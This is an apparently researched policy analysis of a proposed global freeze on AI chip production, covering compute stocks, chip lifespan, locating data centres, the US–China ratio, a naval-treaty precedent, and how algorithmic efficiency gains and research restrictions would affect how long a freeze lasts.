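1,000,000 × 989 × 10¹² per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations

GPT-6 Astra's training run is probably one of the largest so far. If Fithian is right that it used 100,000 chips for four to six months, and those chips were as fast as Nvidia's average product, the run took about 1.6 to 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations. A million H100s could do 1.5 to 2 times as many operations in 100 days, and could train DeepSeek-R1 in less than three hours.

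At least two sites each already have that much hardware. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million. The table uses 2 × 10²⁷ as Astra's total.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Compared with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | About a seventh |
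| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 2 times |
| The five largest sites together | 4.4 million | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 7 times |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 54 million | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 90 times |

Colossus 2 alone could do Astra's training seven times over in a year, so a developer doesn't need the world's whole stock of chips. Nobody could put that whole stock into one training run, since most of it is serving users and belongs to competing companies.

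AI laboratories could also take chips from other users. Much of the world's AI computing power still goes to other work, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Under a freeze, OpenAI could keep adding computing power for some time if it outbid other companies for existing chips.

A freeze would still limit the size of training runs. If production kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would pass 130 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and reach about 350 million a year later. Stopping at 54 million would rule out the largest runs those additional chips would allow, but it would not prevent the next few generations of models.

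### How slowly the stock would shrink

There is little public evidence on how long AI chips last. Epoch AI says they generally last several years, though the exact lifespan is disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, because new deliveries are so large that retirements hardly matter. Under a production freeze, new deliveries would stop and only retirements would change the total.

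Meta published some of the best data on chip failures after training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Over 54 days, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training about 220 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of these chips a year at that rate. The real loss was probably lower, because some of the chips may have worked again after a restart or repair. But these chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

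| Yearly loss | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 46 million | 40 million |
| 9% | 34 million | 21 million |
| 20% | 18 million | 6 million |

Even if 20% of chips failed each year, far above what Meta's data imply, enough hardware would remain after a decade to train something several times the size of Astra in 100 days. The stock would also be young when the freeze began, since nearly nine-tenths of it would have arrived in 2025 and 2026. Owners could make it last longer by running chips at lower power and saving the best ones for important work. Wear alone would shrink the stock very slowly, so governments that wanted it to fall within a few years would have to order owners to retire working chips.

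### Finding the data centres

A chip's owner does not reliably indicate its location, because American companies have data centres in many countries. One of the largest sites that Epoch tracks is in Malaysia. The number of chips that researchers can locate has risen quickly. At first, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* located about 15% of the world total, in 13 American sites. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

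One of these sites is a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated its capacity from satellite images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment. This is good evidence that outsiders can assess a large Chinese site without entering it, although Huawei was not trying to hide the building.

Most of the other 56% is probably in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has yet examined. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million H100-equivalents from the end-2025 count with no known owner. If the same proportion is missing from the current stock of 54 million, about 2.7 million now have no known owner. That is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster someone could assemble.

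Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, but the computing power in a site of that size depends on its chips. The computing equipment in Colossus 2 draws 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Horinger's, which uses older Huawei chips, draws 2.1. A 10-megawatt site could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 2's hardware but about 5,000 with Horinger's. China would therefore find it easier to hide a given amount of computing power using smuggled Nvidia chips than using its own. Each new generation of more efficient chips would also let an owner fit more computing power into a building that satellites might miss, and a production freeze would stop that trend.

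A hidden site with 12,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. This is 40 times the draft treaty's limit but only about a fiftieth of the computation used to train Astra. Even a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out, would need well over a year to match Astra's training. So present methods can probably detect an attempt to move well beyond the frontier, but they could easily miss a violation of the draft treaty.

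The number of suspicious buildings grows very quickly below the 10-megawatt limit. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the worldwide number of data centres at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but to cover the larger group they would need electricity records, informants and cooperation from utilities in the host country.

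### Measuring the American lead

A freeze that covered everyone would keep the ratio between countries at its level on the day the freeze began. Published estimates of that ratio differ widely because they measure different things.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the US share of the performance of AI supercomputers in its database at about 75% and China's at 15%. A 2026 op-ed in The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, gave the same figures for all AI computing capacity, without a source. These figures are probably out of date. Later estimates, which try to count all the leading AI chips and not just known supercomputers, mostly give China a smaller share.

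| Source | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in AI Supercomputers | Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, ownership | Chips that companies owned at the end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, imports | Where chips delivered since 2022 ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Computing power that Chinese users can reach | Not given | About an eighth |

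The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding the central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise China's share to about 9%, close to Epoch AI's estimate from customs records and Chinese production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including smuggled chips and rented cloud computing.

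Negotiators would have to choose whether to count chips by location or by ownership. The American lead is about 7 to 1 by location but at least 13 to 1 by ownership, because American companies also own chips abroad. China might want to count those chips as American, while the United States might argue that a server in Malaysia is under Malaysian control. Rented computing raises a similar problem, since a Chinese company can use an American data centre only until the owner cuts off its access.

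### The ratio with and without a freeze

Suppose a freeze begins at the end of 2026, when the world has 54 million H100-equivalents, of which the United States has 72% and China 10%. The United States would then have 39 million and China 5.4 million.

Without a freeze, the future US–China ratio depends mainly on how fast American purchases grow. In a slow case, the world adds 34 million H100-equivalents every year, as in 2026. In a fast case, annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold each year, to 84 million in 2027 and 210 million in 2028. The United States gets 72% of the additions in both cases. China adds only what it can make, which would be about 1 million in 2027 and 1.25 million in 2028 if Huawei still accounts for 80% of Chinese production.

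| Scenario | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries freeze production | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| No freeze, slow case | 7 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| No freeze, fast case | 7 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| Freeze that China refuses to join | 7 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

China may also get chips from abroad. If it bought or smuggled another million H100-equivalents a year, the American lead would still grow, reaching 9 to 1 at the end of 2028 in the slow case and 26 to 1 in the fast one. The starting ratio of 7 to 1 is probably too favourable to China, because its share of the world's chips has been falling.

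If both countries joined, the ratio could still change as chips wore out. China has received a smaller share of recent deliveries, so its chips are probably older on average and might fail sooner. An agreement that let each country replace broken chips one for one would keep the ratio stable, but it would also keep the total stock from shrinking.

### Why China might refuse or agree

China's strongest reason to refuse a freeze is that its deficit would be permanent. If the agreement collapsed and both countries began training on the same day, the United States could do a training run seven times as large as China's. China would have given up its best chance of closing the gap, which comes in the 2030s, when its memory makers may have caught up and its EUV machines may be ready.

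A freeze that spread to ordinary chips would also hurt China more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy. China would therefore have good reason to insist on a narrow definition of an AI chip.

But refusing improves China's ratio only if the United States stops alone. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it roughly a hundredfold advantage in yearly output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power within a few years would be better off with a fixed deficit of 7 to 1 than with one of 33 to 1.

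China also seems to use its chips efficiently. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is right, China's models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chip count. Beijing might then worry less about the chip ratio than about whether the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, where it can compete on more equal terms.

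### Why the United States might refuse or agree

The same projections give the United States a reason not to stop. If it expects to lead by 33 to 1 in two years, it would give up a large advantage by stopping at 7 to 1. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their treaty, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the risk that inspections would expose sensitive information.

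The growing lead also gives the United States a reason to delay a freeze, while China would want an early one. In the fast case, the American advantage would more than double during a year of negotiation, and the world would add more computing power than it had when the talks began. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to delay, and discourage a last-minute rush to buy chips, by counting only chips delivered before the talks began and putting later deliveries in storage or under joint control.

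The American case for agreeing to a freeze is that the country's lead may be worth less than it appears. A sevenfold lead in chips has produced a lead of only about half a year in models, which stolen parameters or published methods could quickly erase. A freeze now would also preserve a chip ratio that greatly favours the United States, and that could otherwise shrink if China's chip industry matures in the 2030s. If Scher and colleagues are right that nobody can control a superintelligent system, a larger lead would mostly mean that the resulting disaster started in the United States. An official who doesn't accept this last argument will probably find the other two too weak to justify stopping.

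### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have agreed to an unequal ratio before. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build battleships. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. France and Italy could have 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, the signatories also agreed to build no more of these ships for ten years.

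The United States proposed that the navies stop building and base the ratio on their existing strength, much as a chip freeze would. Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would give way. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because he thought his country could not win a building race against a much richer one, which is almost the same as China's best reason to accept a chip freeze.

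In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for their larger fleets to fight near Japan. The delegates also had to decide what to do about unfinished ships. Japan insisted on keeping the Mutsu, a new battleship that the Americans had counted as incomplete. To preserve the balance, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two. A production freeze would cause the same kind of dispute over chips still on the production line.

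The treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, but it limited only the size of cruisers, not their number, and the navies soon competed in those. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It gave Japan better terms than in 1922, including as many submarines as the Americans, yet many Japanese officers considered it a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in the talks that followed it demanded equality. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and the following year Japan laid down the Yamato, the largest battleship ever built.

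This history is mildly encouraging for a pause of about ten years and discouraging for a longer one. Japan, the weaker power, accepted a fixed deficit, but only while its leaders believed that competition would leave it worse off, and its deficit was much smaller than China's would be. The naval treaty could also work without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, whereas a chip treaty would need them.

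### Changing the terms

Negotiators could set unequal caps that let China catch up partway. To reach the Washington Naval Treaty's ratio of 5 to 3 while the American stock stayed at 39 million, China would need about 23 million H100-equivalents, or 18 million more than it has. Chinese factories would take more than a decade to make that many at their likely 2028 output. Nvidia could make them in about nine months at its 2026 rate, but the United States would then be adding to its rival's computing power as part of a pause. For a less ambitious ratio of 4 to 1, China would need about 4 million more than it has.

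Retiring American chips could produce the same ratios without new production. The United States would have to give up about 17 million H100-equivalents to reach 4 to 1, and about 30 million, more than three-quarters of its stock, to reach 5 to 3. The chips' owners would demand enormous compensation. They would more readily accept exchanging their chips for inference-only ones, as in the hardwired pause, because they could still serve customers.

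Both countries could instead retire the same proportion of their training chips. A 90% cut would leave the United States with 3.9 million and China with 540,000. The ratio would still be 7 to 1, but neither could do as much damage if it left the agreement. But hidden chips would matter more. Half a million undeclared H100-equivalents would add less than a tenth to China's present stock but would nearly double what remained after the cut. The deepest cuts should therefore come only after inspectors are confident in the count.

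Shared access would address China's economic loss. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies already rent computing power abroad, which American export controls generally allow with some restrictions. A treaty could guarantee them a share of the world's inference capacity at ordinary prices, perhaps in data centres in neutral countries. This would help Chinese hospitals and businesses, but the host could withdraw access in a crisis, so Beijing would probably want some of the hardware on its own territory, under inspection.

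The United States could compensate China with something other than AI chips. It could lift its controls on equipment for phone and car chips, lower tariffs, or promise that a later agreement would move the ratio closer to equality. That promise would address the grievance that ended the naval treaty, but it might be the hardest option for Congress to accept. Other countries would also want terms of their own. They hold about 18% of the world's AI computing power, nearly twice China's share, and some could use it to train a frontier model if the agreement left them out.

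## Measurements of algorithmic efficiency and the life of a freeze

A freeze would fix the number of chips in the world, but researchers could still find ways to train better models on them. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of AI capability. If efficiency triples in a year, a violator can then get the same result with a third as many chips. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 2 times to 60 times, so how long a freeze would stay effective depends heavily on which estimate is right.

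### Comparing old and new models

The basic method is to compare the computation used to train an older and a newer model with the same test score. If the newer one took half as much, efficiency has doubled. Exact matches are rare, so researchers usually fit a curve to many models and use it to make the comparison.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. In simplified form, their equation is:

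loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective training data)^β

A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. "Effective" means that each parameter and each word of training data counts for more every year, as methods improve. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the gains in the two also multiply.

By this method, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7x a year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or yearly gains of 6.3x to 1.8x.

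Other estimates are close to this one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, compares it with a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study's estimate of about 3 times, inferred from the falling prices of open models. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because a guess adds little evidence and prices are an indirect measure.

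The estimated pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the target score. Early models can reach an easy target with longer training, so better methods appear to contribute little, whereas with a hard target they appear to explain almost everything. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the choice of target alone could change one earlier estimate of the pace by about a factor of ten.

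### Faster estimates from recent models

Most tests become too easy for AI models within a few years, which makes it hard to compare models released far apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never evaluated on the same test. Its efficiency estimates are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

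Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the yearly gain at severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, and reports that different statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. A sixfold yearly gain fits that description and lies near the top of the 2024 interval, so it is a reasonable middle case.

The highest figures come from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training computation, which implies an efficiency gain of 16 to 60 times a year. Unlike the 2024 study, this estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

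These figures measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the computing needed to match an existing model falls. They are probably too high even for that, because test questions leak into training data over time and developers tune newer models to do well on popular tests. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, so each answer takes more computing, which offsets some of what they save in training.

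Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one, also makes catching up easier than advancing the frontier, but it works only if the larger model already exists. A rate of 16 times a year may therefore be a fair guide to how soon a violator could copy today's best model with little compute, but it is a poor guide to how soon anyone could surpass that model.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

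Most estimates assume that an efficiency gain multiplies efficiency by the same factor in a training run of any size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models, removing modern improvements, and measuring how much more computation the models then needed. Most improvements less than doubled efficiency. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but models with all the improvements were only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline.

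The main exception was the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the size of the run. In the experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues put at about 10²² operations, the advantage was a factor of 352.

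A better balance between model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements contributed another factor of 2.6. The combined gain was about 3,400 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year, while the 2024 study's trend implies 22,000 times. The lower figure depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the estimate of how LSTMs scale would change it considerably.

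If large gains require large runs, people with few chips benefit less from better methods. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade. But small hidden clusters could still pose a risk. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week, according to Scher and colleagues. A run of that size could get nearly the full benefit of the transformer.

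The same experiments show why it is risky to extrapolate any past trend. A series of ever larger transformers seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage, with no yearly progress, when compared with an ordinary transformer. Fast progress relative to the methods of 2012 therefore doesn't guarantee further gains over today's methods.

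### How few chips would be enough

Suppose that a freeze begins today and efficiency improves at a constant rate. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would now take about 23,000 H100s for 100 days, if each works at half its rated 16-bit speed. GPT-6 Astra's run, at the 2 × 10²⁷ operations implied by Fithian's estimate, would take about 470,000. The number of chips needed later is:

chips needed = chips needed today ÷ (yearly gain)^years

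| Yearly gain | Years | Operations to match a 10²⁶ run | H100s for 100 days | H100s for 100 days to match Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 | 52,000 |
| 3 times | 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 96 | 1,900 |
| 3 times | 10 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | Less than 1 | 8 |
| 6 times | 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 650 | 13,000 |
| 6 times | 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3 | 60 |
| 6 times | 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
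| 16 times | 2 | 3.9 × 10²³ | 91 | 1,800 |
| 16 times | 5 | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| 16 times | 10 | 9.1 × 10¹³ | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Some of these results are absurd. If efficiency improved 16-fold every year for ten years, one H100 could match the 10²⁶ run in a fifth of a second. The fast rates must slow down at some point, but nobody knows when. Ho and colleagues (2024) found no compelling evidence that extremely small models can match much larger ones. But Scher and colleagues note that people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

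The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations allows for some of this progress. Astra's training run was about 2,000 times larger, so if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, it would take almost seven years before someone could train an equally capable model within the limit. At 6-fold a year it would take about four years, and at 16-fold less than three. At the same three rates, a violator with only 16 H100s could match Astra in a 100-day run after about nine, six or four years.

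Matching Astra would not end a pause, though, since Astra already exists. If a dangerous model would take 100 times Astra's computation with today's methods, these dates would come about four years later with efficiency growing 3 times a year, and about two and a half years later at 6 times a year. The factor of 100 is only an illustration, because nobody can say what the real figure is.

Governments could lower the limits as methods improve, but not indefinitely. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the smallest cluster that needs monitoring must shrink by two-thirds each year. A threshold that starts at 16 H100s would fall to the processing speed of a single RTX 5090 gaming card in a little over three years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

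### Would progress continue without new chips?

The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this growth produced much of the measured progress in algorithms. If training runs stopped growing, developers would lose the gains that appear only in larger runs. They might also fail to discover the methods that produce those gains, because a method that works very well at large scale can look mediocre in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect that limits on computing, including regulatory ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

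A comment in the forum discussion *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further. It argues that most of the clever innovations would not have happened if computing had never become cheaper, because researchers could not have afforded the trial and error behind them.

That argument applies better to the past than to a production freeze. A freeze starting now would leave tens of millions of H100-equivalents in place, so researchers would have far more hardware for experiments than the inventors of the transformer had. Even the draft treaty's limit on training is about 100 times the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gains up to 2023. A freeze would mainly prevent discoveries that need runs larger than today's.

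A freeze would still slow AI development considerably. If computation grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and efficiency by a factor of 3, their combined effect each year equals a 12-fold increase in computation with unchanged methods. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes less than three years, while efficiency alone would take a little over six years to produce it.

Much research also needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these innovations with less computing power than 8 H100s provide. The draft treaty allows twice that much without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a researcher limited to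 8 H100s would have trouble knowing which to keep.

AI systems could make up for some of the lost hardware growth by doing AI research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of that research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Under a production freeze, companies could move chips from serving customers to running these automated researchers. How much this would speed up progress depends on whether research is short of ideas or of chips for experiments, and published studies disagree on which.

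Developers can also improve a finished model without another large training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from conventional to reasoning models is roughly equivalent to using ten times as much computation for initial training, though reasoning models cost much more to run. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that most planned laws on frontier AI assume progress comes from larger training runs, while companies are turning to reasoning instead.

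Discoveries like these would be very hard to undo. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates the effects of new paradigms and more computing at inference as almost impossible to reverse, but the loss of control over new chip production as only difficult to reverse.

### Restricting research as well

Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must restrict research as well as chips. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady gain of about 3 times a year. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7), equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could give governments little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing that chip controls would hardly matter.

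The draft would cover research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across scattered clusters, and work on better AI chips. An international office would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which must stop. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

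The number of people to monitor may be manageable. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Each country would have an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations.

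Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because investors and law-abiding people would leave the field. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, algorithmic efficiency that had been tripling each year would grow by about 12% a year. A violator with 16 H100s would then have to wait more than 90 years, instead of nine, before it could match Astra in 100 days.

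It is optimistic to assume that progress falls in proportion to research effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If a tenfold increase in effort produces only about three times the progress, algorithmic efficiency would still improve by about 40% a year after a 90% cut, and the violator would wait about 30 years. Even that slowdown would greatly extend the useful life of a freeze. However, the calculation is only as reliable as Scher's guess, and a government running a secret programme could ignore the ban.

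### Can governments enforce a research ban?

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. An AI agreement could reward whistleblowers as an American programme for reporting financial fraud does, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

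Inspectors could also review the code for training runs on large declared clusters. An unknown technique that reduced the compute needed for training would be evidence of forbidden research. A violator might still develop such a technique in secret but could use it only on hidden chips. Of Scher's proposals, this one fits best with chip controls, because it keeps violators from using a new method on large clusters, where it would be most valuable.

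The hardest case is a secret data centre where AI systems do the research. Scher notes that such a project would need chips and a capable model but few human experts, so few people could report it. Inspectors could try to keep models that can do research off monitored chips, but nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a particular ability. A violator could also steal a research-capable model and run it on hidden chips.

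The rules would also be hard to write. Nobody can reliably predict which research will reduce the compute needed for training. Epoch AI suspects that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, so a developer might make large gains by selecting or generating better text without inventing a new algorithm. Scher suggests limits on AI-generated data or on the subjects it covers, but the methods for proving which data went into a model are not ready for use.

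A ban on research would have serious drawbacks even if it worked. Governments could use their enforcement powers to spy on researchers, suppress legitimate work or persecute opponents, dangers that Scher acknowledges. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it.

The legal precedents are mixed. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. The United States classed encryption as a weapon until 1996, but its attempt to restrict the RSA algorithm failed.

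Governments could instead restrict what declared chips do. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to make companies use all their computing power to serve outside users, leaving none for training or experiments. Officials would not have to judge which ideas are dangerous. But customers could still ask the models for help with AI research and test the results on small clusters of their own. The group recommends this measure only as a stopgap.

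### How long a hardwired pause could last

Eichengreen and colleagues forecast that the hardwired pause would last a decade or more, conditional on efficiency gains, and they accept in Mint that cheating may become easier to hide as algorithms improve. They don't estimate how quickly the pause would fail, but this can be estimated roughly from what inspectors can detect.

Suppose inspectors can reliably find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents but nothing smaller. Matching Astra in 100 days now takes about 47 times as many chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a violator could match Astra with an undetectable cluster after three and a half years. If it improves sixfold each year, that would take about two years. The pause could prevent this for ten years only if efficiency improved by less than about 1.5 times a year. If governments needed to prevent only models that would now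 take 100 times Astra's computation, the pause could last ten years with efficiency improving by up to 2.3 times a year.

The second case is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 times a year, but not with most other estimates. The first would probably require restrictions on research. The earlier example, in which a 90% cut in effort left a gain of 40% a year, would just meet it. Both limits are somewhat generous, because a violator willing to train for a year instead of 100 days would need only about a quarter as many chips.

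Retiring old training chips would make such a cluster harder to assemble, but if researchers in the proposed scientific preserves published a way to train models with less compute, violators could use it on their hidden chips. Supervisors would therefore have to keep efficiency research out of the preserves or prevent its publication, which would bring back many of the difficulties of a research ban.
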